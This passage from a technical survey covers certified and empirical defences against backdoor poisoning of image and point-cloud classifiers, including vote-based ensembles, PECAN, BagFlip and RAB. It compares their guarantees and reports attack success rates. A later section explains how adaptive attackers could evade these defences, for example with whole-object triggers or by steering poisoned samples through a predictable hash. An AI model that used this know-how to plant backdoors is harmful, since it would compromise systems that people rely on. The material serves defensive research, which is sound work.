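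A trigger can also narrow the vote gap without changing the winner. Xiang and colleagues placed their cluster where it raised a clean classifier's probability for the target class. If sub-models trained on clean data respond the same way, a triggered chair will get fewer votes for "chair" and more for "toilet" than an ordinary chair, so its certificate will be smaller. The certified accuracies in the tables above come from ordinary test images, so they may overstate the protection for triggered ones.

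### Attack success beyond the certified limit

Wang and Feizi tested Deep Partition Aggregation against backdoors on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. They selected training images at random, placed a black square in the centre of each and changed the label to the target class. They then added the square to all 50,000 test images and counted how many the ensemble assigned to the target class. The table shows these attack success rates for a single network and for ensembles of different sizes.

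| Trigger | Poisoned images | Single network | k = 4 | k = 9 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27% | 56.86% | 50.64% | 22.51% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 64 | 85.22% | 78.34% | 64.57% | 56.71% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.04% | 92.21% | 88.70% | 83.50% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.27% | 96.45% | 97.24% | 97.25% |
| 1 pixel | 384 | 0.52% | 0.37% | 0.27% | 0.20% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 4.48% | 0.96% | 0.35% |
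| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 66.90% | 16.93% | 2.13% |

Sixteen sub-models nearly eliminate the one-pixel backdoor, even with 3,843 poisoned images. Against the larger square trigger, they help considerably with 32 poisoned images but hardly at all with 384, which is only 0.03% of the training set.

With 16 sub-models, the certificate covers at most eight insertions or removals. Wang and Feizi's attacker alters existing images, and each altered image counts as one removal and one insertion, so the limit is four poisoned images. The attacks in the table are eight to almost a thousand times this size, so the certificate guarantees none of the reductions shown there.

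With 16 sub-models, the ensemble classified 18% of clean images correctly, compared with 53% for the single network, so it probably mislabelled most triggered images too.

### Why splitting helps without a guarantee

The certificate assumes that one poisoned image can control a sub-model, but in practice it usually takes more. Wang and Feizi attribute the reduction in attack success to an effect they call poisoning overfitting, in which an attack becomes less successful as the training set shrinks, even though the percentage of poisoned samples stays the same.

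Splitting the data at random keeps the percentage of poisoned images roughly constant. With 32 poisoned images and 16 parts, each sub-model receives about two poisoned images among 80,000. Voting can still help because attack success also depends on the number of poisoned images. A sub-model can memorise two of them without learning that a black square always means the target class. If only the proportion mattered, every sub-model would learn the backdoor as well as a single network would, and voting would not help.

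With 384 poisoned images, each sub-model receives about 24. That is enough to teach it the 16 × 16 square, an easy trigger that covers a sixteenth of the picture. A single dark pixel is much harder to learn, and even 3,843 poisoned images, or about 240 per sub-model, have little effect.

The proportion of poisoned images still matters. A single network trained with 32 poisoned images among 1.28 million had an attack success rate of 70%. Together, four sub-models that each received about 32 among 320,000 had a rate of 92%. Splitting therefore gives each sub-model fewer poisoned images, but also fewer clean images to outweigh them.

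The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training-set size on overfitting to poisoned data, because Wang and Feizi also made the networks smaller. They divided the width of each layer by about the square root of k, so the 16 sub-models were a quarter as wide as the single network. This kept the total training time to 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single network, but narrower networks may also be worse at learning a faint trigger. Training the same network on sets of different sizes would show how much of the reduction comes from having less data.

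Poisoning overfitting also depends on the attack. Wang and Feizi suggest that an attacker might design poisoned samples that avoid it, and the larger square, an easily learned trigger, already weakens the defence.

### An independent comparison

Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias of the Final Model*, tested a range of other researchers' defences. According to Wang and Feizi, the results suggest that Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are fairly effective compared with the alternatives, whether the poisoned samples are labelled correctly or incorrectly.

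Baracaldo and colleagues also measured whether each defence made the model less accurate for particular groups within the data. Many did, and the researchers recommend measuring this routinely when evaluating defences.

Splitting the training set could easily reduce accuracy on rare classes, because they have few samples to divide. GTSRB has about 900 training images per class on average. If it is split into 100 parts, each sub-model receives about nine images of a typical traffic sign, and about two of a sign with only 200 training images. A sub-model with too few clean images to learn a rare sign will tend to vote for a more common one, and the majority vote cannot correct this error if most sub-models make it.

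## Guarantees that cover both the poisoned data and the trigger

A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the test input, but each of the certificates described so far covers only one of these. Deep Partition Aggregation limits what poisoned samples can do, while PointCert limits what added points can do to a test object. Suppose an attacker has poisoned a classifier's training data and put a sticker on a picture of a frog. There are four possible answers to compare:

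| | Frog without sticker | Frog with sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | Wanted answer | Answer A |
| Poisoned training data | Answer B | Actual answer |

In a backdoor attack, the actual answer comes from a poisoned model classifying a picture that contains the trigger. A certificate for training samples can only prove that this answer equals A, the answer a clean model would give for the same triggered picture, while a certificate for test pixels can only prove that it equals B, the poisoned model's answer for the clean picture. Even together, they don't guarantee the wanted answer, which is the one a clean model would give for the clean picture. If the wanted answer is "frog" but A, B and the actual answer are all "deer", both certificates hold and the attack has still succeeded.

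Some definitions of a backdoor certificate cover only the effect of the poisoned training data. In *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022), the certified test input already contains the trigger. A joint certificate must also cover the trigger's effect, by relating the poisoned model's prediction on the triggered input to the prediction wanted for the clean input. This gap matters in practice. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) reports that backdoor attacks broke both Deep Partition Aggregation and defences certified only for test-time changes.

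### One sub-model for each set of pixels

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, close the gap by dividing the features instead of the samples. The ℓ0 in the title means that they count how many features an attacker changes, however large each change is. Their method, feature partition aggregation, has three steps:

1. The defender divides the pixel positions into T sets that don't overlap.
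2. The defender trains one sub-model for each set. It receives every training image and every label, but all pixels outside its set are zero.
3. At test time, each sub-model receives the same positions from the new image, and the sub-models vote.

A changed pixel position affects only one sub-model, whether the attacker changes it in training, at test time or both. The certificate is therefore half the vote gap, rounded down:

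r = ⌊(n(c) − n(c′) − t) / 2⌋

The votes n(c) and n(c′) and the tie-break t are as in Deep Partition Aggregation, but r now counts pixel positions. If A_train is the set of positions changed in at least one training image, and A_test is the set changed in the test image, the label is safe as long as

|A_train ∪ A_test| ≤ r

A 3 × 3 sticker in the same corner of every image counts as nine positions, whether it appears in one training image or in all 50,000. If the sticker is in a different corner at test time, the total is 18. A certificate of 25 positions on CIFAR-10 therefore covers up to 1.25 million altered training pixels. With 180 sub-models, 41.0% of the test images were classified correctly with a certificate of at least 25.

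Hammoudeh and Lowd also considered data other than images. In a sensor network, for example, each sensor may supply one column of the data table, so an attacker who controls one sensor can alter every row. Deep Partition Aggregation offers no certificate in that case, because every sample is poisoned.

The certificate formula holds for any division of the pixels, but the vote gap depends heavily on how the defender divides them. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, and the middle of an image usually contains most of the object. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore assign pixels to the sub-models in turn, so that each receives a sparse sample of the whole image. Compared with a random division, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The number of sub-models has to suit the image width, because with 32 sub-models and images 32 pixels wide, each sub-model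 would receive a single column of pixels.

The random crops and flips used in training could also break the separation by moving a pixel from one sub-model's set into another's. Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid this by blanking out the pixels outside a sub-model's set before they crop or flip the image.

### Four sub-models and one corrupted vote

Hammoudeh and Lowd combine their method with the run-off election described earlier, and their small example shows why. In it, four sub-models each receive one feature and score three labels. The table replaces the original numbered labels with animal names.

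| Sub-model | Frog | Deer | Cat | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | Cat |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Frog |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Frog |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Deer |

Ties go to the label that comes first in the table. "Frog" wins the ordinary vote by two to one, so the certificate is ⌊(2 − 1) / 2⌋ = 0. An attacker who controls the feature of sub-model 2 could switch its vote to "deer", which would then win by two to one.

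The same attack fails in a run-off. "Deer" now has two votes, and "frog" and "cat" have one each, so "frog" reaches the run-off on the tie-break. Before the attack, three of the four sub-models scored "frog" above "deer". Corrupting one of them makes it two against two, and "frog" wins the tie. Promoting "cat" instead would also fail, because three sub-models also scored "frog" above "cat". The run-off therefore certifies one feature, while the ordinary vote certifies none.

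On MNIST with 60 sub-models, the run-off raised the median certificate from 9 pixels to 12 and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 87.2%.

### Larger certificates and lower accuracy

Hammoudeh and Lowd report the median certificate over all test images, ranking misclassified images below all others. A median of 13 means at least half the test images received the correct label and a certificate for 13 or more pixels. The next table gives their results with the run-off. A single undivided network has a clean accuracy of 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.6% on MNIST.

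| Dataset | Sub-models | Clean accuracy | Median certificate (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 91.8% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 75.0% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 62.4% | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 53.5% | 5 |
| MNIST | 5 | 99.5% | 2 |
| MNIST | 25 | 96.1% | 10 |
| MNIST | 60 | 87.2% | 12 |
| MNIST | 150 | 67.3% | 5 |

With 115 sub-models, each one classifies a CIFAR-10 photograph from about nine of its 1,024 pixels. Their combined vote is right 62% of the time, and the ensemble makes about eight times as many errors as the undivided network. With 250 sub-models, each has only about four pixels, and the votes become too divided to support a large certificate.

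Hammoudeh and Lowd say that their extra guarantees come "essentially for free". They compare their method, feature partition aggregation, with randomised ablation, a certified defence against test-time changes only. Like PointGuard, randomised ablation classifies many random samples of the input, each keeping a few pixels and masking the rest. Its best median certificate is 10 pixels on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with clean accuracies of 64.7% and 93.1%. Feature partition aggregation reaches the same median with 75.0% and 96.1%. The claim is therefore fair relative to randomised ablation, but switching from an undivided network would lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 20 points for a median of 10 pixels and by 33 points for a median of 13.

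Once the ensemble was trained, the method certified a CIFAR-10 prediction in 7.3 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomised ablation, which evaluates up to 100,000 masked images. Training the 115 sub-models took about ten times as long as training randomised ablation's single network, although a defender with enough processors can train them in parallel.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested two tabular datasets. For predicting temperatures to within 3 °C, the median certificate was 4 features, compared with 1 for randomised ablation. Accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 92.6% for an undivided model. For predicting house prices to within 15%, the median was 3 features, again compared with 1, and accuracy fell from 88.1% to 65.5%.

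### Patches that fit within the certificate

The best median certificates, 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST, are large enough to cover a 3 × 3 patch (nine pixels) but not a 4 × 4 patch (16 pixels). If the patch is always in the same place, a defender could certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against a 3 × 3 trigger by using 40 sub-models, which would lower clean accuracy by 20 points. On MNIST, 25 sub-models would be enough and would lower clean accuracy by only 3.5 points.

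The number of images with certificates falls gradually as patches get larger. The 41.0% of CIFAR-10 images with certificates for 25 pixels are safe from any 5 × 5 patch. Derandomised smoothing, a defence designed specifically for patches added at test time, certifies 57.7% against patches of this size. However, its certified accuracy depends on the patch's shape, ranging from 0% to 72.7% for rectangles of 24 pixels. Feature partition aggregation certifies 41.6% for any shape of that size.

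A large certificate isn't always desirable. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that some small changes to an input should change the model's answer. For example, a horizontal line across the top of a handwritten 1 turns it into a 7.

Triggers that cover the whole image, such as the warp in *WaNet*, are out of reach.

### Wrong labels

The certificate also assumes that the attacker does not change the training labels. Every sub-model uses every label, so in the worst case a single wrong label could change all the votes. The main guarantee therefore does not cover the attacks of Gu and colleagues and of Xiang and colleagues, which use wrong labels. It also does not cover any attack that inserts new samples.

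Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that whether an attacker can change labels depends on the application, and that researchers commonly regard attacks with correct labels as the stronger threat. The assumption that the attacker can't change labels suits the sensor network, where the attacker supplies one measurement and someone else supplies the labels, but not a dataset of labelled images collected from strangers.

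In their supplement, Hammoudeh and Lowd extend the method to changed labels by dividing the samples as well as the pixels, so that each label reaches only one sub-model. The certificate is still half the vote gap, and it bounds the number of changed pixel positions plus the number of changed labels. A certificate of 13 would cover a nine-pixel trigger and four wrong labels. However, with 25 sub-models on CIFAR-10, each would train on about 41 pixels from each of only 2,000 images. A second version keeps more information by giving each sub-model its pixels from all the images but only its share of the labels. The supplement proves both guarantees, but experiments are needed to show which gives larger certificates.

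Both proofs require that the attacker can't influence how samples are assigned to sub-models, for example because each image is assigned by its place in a fixed list. The supplement defines the assignment as a function of the sample's features and label. If that function were a hash of the pixels, an attacker could reassign images throughout the ensemble by changing one pixel in every image.

### Proving each sub-model immune to the trigger

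PECAN, the method of Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, divides only the samples and deals with the trigger separately. The defender first fixes the largest trigger to guard against, for example any change to at most s pixels. PECAN then proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the training set with a hash function and trains a network on each part, as in Deep Partition Aggregation.
2. For each network, it tries to prove that no trigger of the chosen size can change the network's label for the test image. If it finds no proof, the network abstains.
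3. It counts the proven votes for the winner (N₁), the proven votes for the runner-up (N₂) and the abstentions (N₃).

The certificate is then

r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋

and covers r inserted or removed training samples combined with any trigger of the chosen size. The winner itself comes from an ordinary vote that includes the abstaining networks, so abstentions affect only the certificate.

Suppose 50 networks classify the frog, with 30 proven votes for "frog", 4 for "deer", 6 for other labels and 10 abstentions. The formula certifies the prediction against eight poisoned samples if "frog" wins ties. In the worst case, the trigger makes all ten abstaining networks vote "deer" and eight poisoned samples switch eight proven votes from "frog" to "deer", leaving 22 votes each. Each network that votes "frog" without a proof therefore lowers the certificate by one sample.

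Zhang and colleagues define the runner-up as the label that comes second in the ordinary vote, but this may not be the most dangerous label. If the ten abstaining networks had all voted "deer" and the six proven votes for other labels had all gone to "cat", then "cat" would be the greater danger, because the trigger could switch the abstaining networks to "cat" too. The defender should therefore calculate the certificate against every other label and use the smallest result.

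The same calculation works when the data is already poisoned and the image already has a trigger. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the attack is within the limits, the answer is the same as it would have been with clean data and a clean image. Separate certificates for the data and the image do not provide this joint guarantee.

PECAN can use any method of proving robustness to test-time changes. Zhang and colleagues chose CROWN-IBP, which calculates bounds on a network's outputs over all the allowed changes to the input. The bounds are conservative, so some networks abstain even though no allowed trigger could change their predictions. To reduce abstentions, the researchers also used CROWN-IBP during training.

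The PECAN paper tests the defence on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, a malware dataset. Against attacks in the style of *BadNets*, PECAN reduced the average attack success rate from 90.2% to 0.7%. The paper also tests an attack on malware detectors in which the attacker changes a few influential features in harmless training programs, then gives malware the same values so that the detector classifies it as harmless. PECAN reduced the average success rate of this attack from 66.4% to 2.2%.

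### Certificates from random noise

Earlier joint certificates rely on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise many times and takes the most common prediction. For backdoors, this means adding noise to the training data and training a new model each time.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, use Gaussian noise. As Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the certificate, it covers poisoning whose total size is below a bound b:

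√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < b

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th training image and ‖δᵢ‖ is its length as a vector. The sum runs over the whole training set, so the budget is soon spent. The largest bound reported for CIFAR-10 is at most 3. With colour values between 0 and 1, turning a black pixel white adds 3 to the sum, one for each colour channel. Three such pixels in the entire training set are enough to reach the limit. If the attacker poisons 50 images equally, the change to each must be smaller than about a quarter of one such pixel.

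RAB's certificate also compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned data, using the same triggered input for both. It therefore connects the actual answer to A in the first table, but it doesn't show that the trigger is harmless to a model trained on clean data.

Wang et al. (2020), who are not the Finite Aggregation group, applied randomised smoothing to attacks that change a limited number of features. In *BagFlip* (2022), Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni judge the certificates of both earlier methods ineffective in practice because they weaken as the number of features grows.

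BagFlip combines bagging with noise. For each model, it draws k training samples at random and randomly changes some of their features and labels. It also randomly changes some features of the test input. Bagging keeps poisoned images out of most bags (about 90% of them if 60 of 60,000 training images are poisoned and k is 100), and the noise hides the trigger in the test input.

To obtain a certificate, BagFlip considers the worst model consistent with the observed votes. In a simplified example by Zhang and colleagues, the random draws fall into three groups, and an attack changes how likely each group is:

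| Group | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose the winning label has 95% of the vote before the attack. In the worst case, its votes come first from the draws that the attack makes rarer, so it wins all of groups 1 and 2 and half of group 3 (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.95). After the attack, the same draws have a total probability of 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is still above one half, so the label is certified. BagFlip searches for the largest number of poisoned samples at which this total stays above one half.

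BagFlip estimates the vote from a limited number of trained models, so its certificate has a small probability of error. The defender can reuse those models for only a fixed number of predictions before training new ones, while PECAN's networks can be reused for any number. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two, PECAN matched or exceeded BagFlip's certified robustness and computed a certificate in seconds, while BagFlip took hours.

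### Comparing the joint certificates

The four main methods limit the attacker in different ways, so their certificates can't be ranked by a single number.

| Method | Changes to training data | Trigger at test time | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature partition aggregation | r pixel positions, in any number of images, with labels unchanged | Counts towards the same r positions | None |
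| PECAN | r samples inserted or removed | At most s pixels, anywhere in the image | None |
| BagFlip | r samples altered, with at most s changes to the features and label of each | At most s features | Small |
| RAB | Total size below b | Already in the input being compared | Small |

Zhang and colleagues object that feature partition aggregation can't handle triggers that move from image to image. If a 3 × 3 patch appears in many different places during training, the changed pixels soon cover more positions than any feature partition aggregation certificate allows. PECAN counts changed pixels within each image, so the total is still only nine. However, feature partition aggregation tolerates poison in every training image, which would exceed any PECAN certificate.

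Of the two defences, PECAN is better suited to an ordinary backdoor with wrong labels, but it can certify predictions against only a small amount of poisoning. With the same networks, its certificate can never be larger than Deep Partition Aggregation's, because abstentions only reduce the vote gap. With the 250 networks described earlier, PECAN could therefore certify at most 13.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 50 insertions or removals, and probably far fewer if it also had to guard against a trigger.

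All these methods lose some clean accuracy in exchange for their guarantees. Each of PECAN's networks learns from a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy, and training them to resist triggers usually lowers it further. BagFlip uses small bags and adds noise, which Zhang and colleagues say leads to low accuracy on datasets that can't tolerate much noise.

### From small images to photographs

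The experiments behind these certificates, published between 2020 and 2024, mostly use small images. Weber and colleagues also tested ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that certified poisoning defences generally avoid the full ImageNet because of the computation needed for training.

*FullCert* (2024) presents another deterministic certificate that covers both training and inference. Its results aren't directly comparable with those of the methods above because it measures the attacker's changes differently. Those methods count the changed features or, in RAB's case, measure the total size of the changes.

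Large images are a further problem for feature partition aggregation. ImageNet classifiers commonly take inputs of 224 × 224, or 50,176 pixels, and the 30 × 30 trigger that Subramanya and colleagues used covers 900 of them. A certificate for 900 pixels needs a lead of 1,800 votes, and therefore at least 1,800 sub-models with about 28 pixels each. Giving each sub-model a square tile would reduce the lead needed, since the trigger would touch at most four tiles of 32 × 32 pixels. But Hammoudeh and Lowd found that dividing images into blocks or bands generally performs poorly, because many sub-models then receive little of the object.

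PECAN could replace CROWN-IBP with a method that proves robustness to a single patch, which is easier than proving it for 900 pixels scattered anywhere. It would still have to divide the training set, and doing so left clean accuracy at only 18% in Wang and Feizi's ImageNet experiment with 16 sub-models.

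## Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who has read a paper on a defence can change the trigger, the poisoned samples or both to get round it. An adaptive test lets the attacker design an attack to get past the defence and measures how well that attack works.

### A fair adaptive test

In a fair test, the attacker knows the whole method and its settings. For CloudFort, this means the positions of the cutting planes and the cut-offs for γ and δ. The attacker doesn't know values that the defender can choose at random and keep private, such as a key. The poisoning budget and the limits on the trigger stay the same as in the ordinary test, since a higher success rate might otherwise reflect a stronger attacker. The attacker tries to change the defended system's final answer, not just the label that the undefended classifier gives to the whole input.

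A defence tested against adaptive attacks still needs testing against simple ones. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK* that a defence can cope with difficult attacks and still fail against easy ones. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, a *BadNets* attack had an average success rate of 93.8% against one clustering defence.

Lan and colleagues tested CloudFort against only one attack, which they did not adapt to the defence, and CloudFort still failed on the car-to-plant pair. The method first appeared as a preprint, and Parsons and Li cite a version that *IET Computer Vision* published in 2025.

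An adaptive attacker would try to break the assumption behind each kind of splitting:

| Assumption | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| The trigger fits in one region | CloudFort, and image defences that mask or cover one area |
| Part of a trigger does not work alone | CloudFort when a plane cuts the trigger, and PointGuard and PointCert outside their certificates |
| Poisoned samples reach fewer than half the sub-models | Deep Partition Aggregation and related methods |
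| The attacker cannot choose which sub-model trains on a sample | Deep Partition Aggregation and related methods, outside their certificates |

### Triggers that cover the whole object

One of the triggers in *PointBA* rotates the entire object. IRBA, by Gao and colleagues, deforms the object around several points and blends the deformations smoothly. *iBA* (Bian, Tian and Liu, 2024) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape and rebuilds it. The small errors in the rebuilt shape are the trigger.

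These triggers aren't confined to one octant. For example, a backdoor may make the classifier label a rotated chair "toilet". All 32 partial clouds that CloudFort makes from that chair are rotated too. If the classifier labels them all "toilet", γ is 0, so CloudFort treats the object as clean and returns "toilet". PointCert's certificate doesn't cover such triggers either.

This follows from the decision rules, not from an experiment. Bian and colleagues tested iBA against outlier removal, two filters designed for evasion attacks and the detector PointCRT, none of which splits the point cloud. Their results are therefore relevant to CloudFort's assumption but do not measure how often iBA would defeat CloudFort.

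In *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reran the PointBA and IRBA attacks on ModelNet40 alongside their own, which alters many small patches of an object. They also repeated the attacks with data augmentation, which makes random changes to the point clouds. The table shows attack success rates for PointNet++.

| Trigger | No augmentation | Random rotation, up to 10° | Random removal of up to 20% of points |
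|---|---|---|---|
| Added cluster (PointBA) | 98.9% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Rotation by 10° (PointBA) | 96.7% | 7.7% | 96.1% |
| Smooth deformation (IRBA) | 98.3% | 97.7% | 94.9% |
| Altered patches (Feng and colleagues) | 98.0% | 98.2% | 97.2% |

Random rotation during training nearly eliminates the rotation trigger. Bian and colleagues explain that correctly labelled objects then appear at the same angles as the poisoned ones, so the classifier learns to ignore the angle. For a defender who controls training, rotation is a less demanding remedy for this trigger than splitting.

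Removing a fifth of the points barely weakens any of the attacks. This doesn't show how well they would work against PointGuard, which keeps fewer than 1% of the points in each sample.

Bian and colleagues also rebuilt every training cloud with a second autoencoder, of a different design from the attacker's, before training the classifier. On ModelNet10, a smaller benchmark with ten categories, this cut attack success to 2.8% for the rotation trigger, 6.5% for IRBA and 21.6% for iBA, but only to 57.8% for an added cluster. Clean accuracy stayed above 93% throughout. The method works best against triggers that CloudFort can't isolate and worst against the compact cluster that Lan and colleagues designed CloudFort to counter, so combining the two would be worth testing.

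Some recent attacks still keep the trigger in one place. *SFIBA* (Yin and colleagues, 2025) confines each faint image trigger to a single block, so a defence that hid that block would remove the trigger, however hard it is to see. *STONE* (Shan, Lian and Wang, 2025) adds a sphere of points to an object and varies the sphere to select one of several target classes. Shan and colleagues preferred a sphere to rotation, IRBA and iBA partly because its position and size are easy to adjust. Each sphere is a compact cluster, so CloudFort's assumption should hold unless a cutting plane crosses the sphere. These conclusions about both attacks are inferences from the trigger designs, not results of tests against a splitting defence. *STONE*'s survey of point-cloud defences covers only outlier removal.

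### Triggers that work when incomplete

Feng and colleagues place the same small disturbance in 16 of an object's 32 patches, choosing those with the most irregular surfaces because people are less likely to notice a change there. With all 16 patches altered, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time on average across four classifiers. With only eight altered at test time, it still succeeded 83.4% of the time, with rates between 77% and 86% for individual classifiers.

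If the 16 patches were spread evenly, each octant would contain two of them, so each of CloudFort's partial clouds would keep 14. Since eight are usually enough, most or all of the partial clouds would probably receive the attacker's label. But Feng and colleagues did not run CloudFort or any other splitting defence. Their attacker also controls training and optimises the trigger together with the classifier. An attacker who can only contribute poisoned data might not be able to make the trigger as redundant.

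The same trigger might be less effective against PointCert, even without a certificate, because PointCert hashes the points into groups, which may destroy the fine local changes that make up the trigger.

Bian and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by simulating new scans of triggered objects. When they sampled fresh points evenly from the surface, as a handheld scanner might, iBA's success rate fell from 99.5% to 66.1%. Part of the trigger therefore lay in the arrangement of the points rather than the underlying shape. When they kept only ten horizontal slices, to imitate a vehicle's laser scanner, the attack succeeded 89.9% of the time. But clean accuracy on such scans was only 41.5%, so some of those successes may have been ordinary misclassifications.

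In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained image networks on incomplete triggers and used the complete trigger at test time. Their attack targets defences that expect poisoned samples to form a separate cluster in a network's internal features, so it bears on splitting only indirectly. A network trained on fragments of a trigger may still respond when a defender hides part of it, though the attack's success with the complete trigger doesn't show how often this would happen. That possibility is a reason not to rely on the fragility that Li and colleagues found when they moved a fixed trigger by a few pixels.

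### Poisoning enough sub-models

Deep Partition Aggregation with k sub-models can certify a prediction against at most k/2 training-set changes, whether the trigger is a cluster or a whole object. The table shows the fewest sub-models that could certify a prediction, even with a unanimous vote, against attacks of three sizes on ModelNet40's 9,843 training clouds. Each altered cloud counts as two changes.

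| Poisoned clouds | Changes | Sub-models needed | Training clouds per sub-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 inserted (as in Xiang and colleagues) | 15 | 30 | 328 or 329 |
| 98 altered (1% of the training set) | 196 | 392 | 25 |
| 984 altered (10%, as in Feng and colleagues) | 1,968 | 3,936 | 2 or 3 |

A sub-model's 25 training clouds cannot include an example of each of the 40 classes. Certificates are therefore realistic only against attackers with small budgets.

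Many standard tests poison far more images than certified ensembles have been shown to withstand. Abad and colleagues found that researchers most often poison 1% or 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, or 1,000 changes if the attacker alters existing images, because each alteration counts as a removal and an addition. Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 50 sub-models could certify its predictions on half of the test images against only nine changes.

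The defence may still help outside its certificate if the backdoor is hard to learn from a few samples. Bian and colleagues found that rotation and IRBA became much less successful when only 1% of ModelNet10 was poisoned, while iBA still worked well. Splitting the training set could therefore weaken some of the whole-object triggers that defeat CloudFort. But Bian and colleagues trained one classifier on all the data, so their results don't show how well a vote among sub-models would work.

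### Choosing where a sample goes

Levine and Feizi's hash is the sum of an image's pixel values, so anyone who knows the number of parts can calculate where an image will go, and a slight change in brightness can send it to a different part. An attacker could use this to concentrate 32 poisoned images in nine of 16 parts, whose sub-models form a majority. Each of those nine parts would then get three or four poisoned images, instead of the average of two if the images were spread over all 16.

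This can't break the certificate, which already holds for an attacker who chooses the most damaging parts. Outside the certificate, it could make an attack more successful. Wang and Feizi chose the images to poison at random in their ImageNet experiments, so their success rates don't reflect deliberate concentration.

Wang and Feizi reply that a defender can include secret random weights in the hash, which makes it hard to control which part a sample goes to. An attacker can still change the image but can't predict where it will go. The defender has to keep the weights fixed because the proof requires identical samples to always go to the same part. In a fair adaptive test, the attacker would therefore know how the hash works but not the weights. Secrecy offers less protection against an attacker with enough samples to poison most of the parts without controlling where each sample goes.

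### Inside and outside a certificate

A certificate's proof covers every attack of the stated kind and size, even if the attacker knows the entire defence, so adaptive tests are unnecessary for those attacks. The defender still has to check that the software implements the defence as the proof assumes and that the real attacker is limited to such attacks.

If a defence is certified against every attack of one size and a known attack succeeds at a larger size, only stronger proofs or stronger attacks can show whether the defence can be broken at the sizes in between.

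For Wang and Feizi's 16 sub-models on ImageNet, a certificate can cover four altered images, while their own attack sometimes succeeded with 32. An adaptive attacker might need fewer than 32. CloudFort has no certificate, so tests are the only evidence of how well it works against attacks of any size.

### From single objects to driving scenes

When the input is a street scene rather than a single object, a backdoor can make objects disappear as well as change their labels. In Parsons and Li's 2026 attack on object detectors, PointPillars reported triggered pedestrians and cyclists as cars, and another 26% were missing from its output altogether. A defence that votes over partial scenes would therefore have to count missing boxes as well as labels, but a box can also be missing because the defence itself removed the pedestrian from the partial scene.

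A defender could instead cut out each detected object and run CloudFort on it alone. This works only if the detector finds the object first, which it failed to do for the 26% that disappeared. The trigger also surrounds the middle of the pedestrian or cyclist, where CloudFort's cutting planes would meet. Most of the octants would therefore contain part of the trigger, and removing any one of them would leave the rest in place.

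Parsons and Li tested no defences, but they give several reasons to expect trouble when methods built for single objects face a whole scene:

- Distant pedestrians and cyclists consist of few points, so a filter that removes or thins out points may erase the people it is meant to protect.
- Existing filters expect a few thousand points, while a driving scene has around 100,000.
- Methods that search the training data for unusual samples usually compute one set of features per sample. In a street scene, those features mix the trigger with many ordinary objects.

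They also cite a 2024 study by Zhang, Hou and Yuan of evasion attacks on laser-based detectors. Rotating, flipping or scaling the scene was among the most effective defences against attackers who didn't expect it, but gave little protection once the attacker knew which transformation the defender used. This shows that a defence that alters its input can prove much weaker when tested against an attacker who adapts to it, although the study didn't involve backdoors.

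Splitting the training set is another option, because Parsons and Li poisoned only 16 of 3,260 training scenes. That counts as 32 changes, so a certificate would need at least 64 detectors, each trained on about 51 scenes. Parsons and Li started from a detector that someone else had trained. A defender who trusted such a detector might get useful results by training from it on 51 scenes, but would still need a rule for combining the boxes from all the detectors into one answer.

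Such a certificate could also fail to cover the whole attack. Parsons and Li optimised the trigger to make an unpoisoned detector see a car, and their main comparison doesn't show how the unpoisoned PointPillars responds to it. If the trigger fools a clean detector, limiting the effect of the poisoned scenes won't restore the pedestrian. Their experiments added the trigger to recorded scans digitally and used a single training run for each setting, so the success rates on a real street could differ.

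### How researchers usually test defences

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Researchers considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of the defences (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Abad and colleagues claim in their introduction that such tests almost never happen, which contradicts this count. The count is more informative than the claim, but it doesn't show how hard researchers tried to break their own defences.

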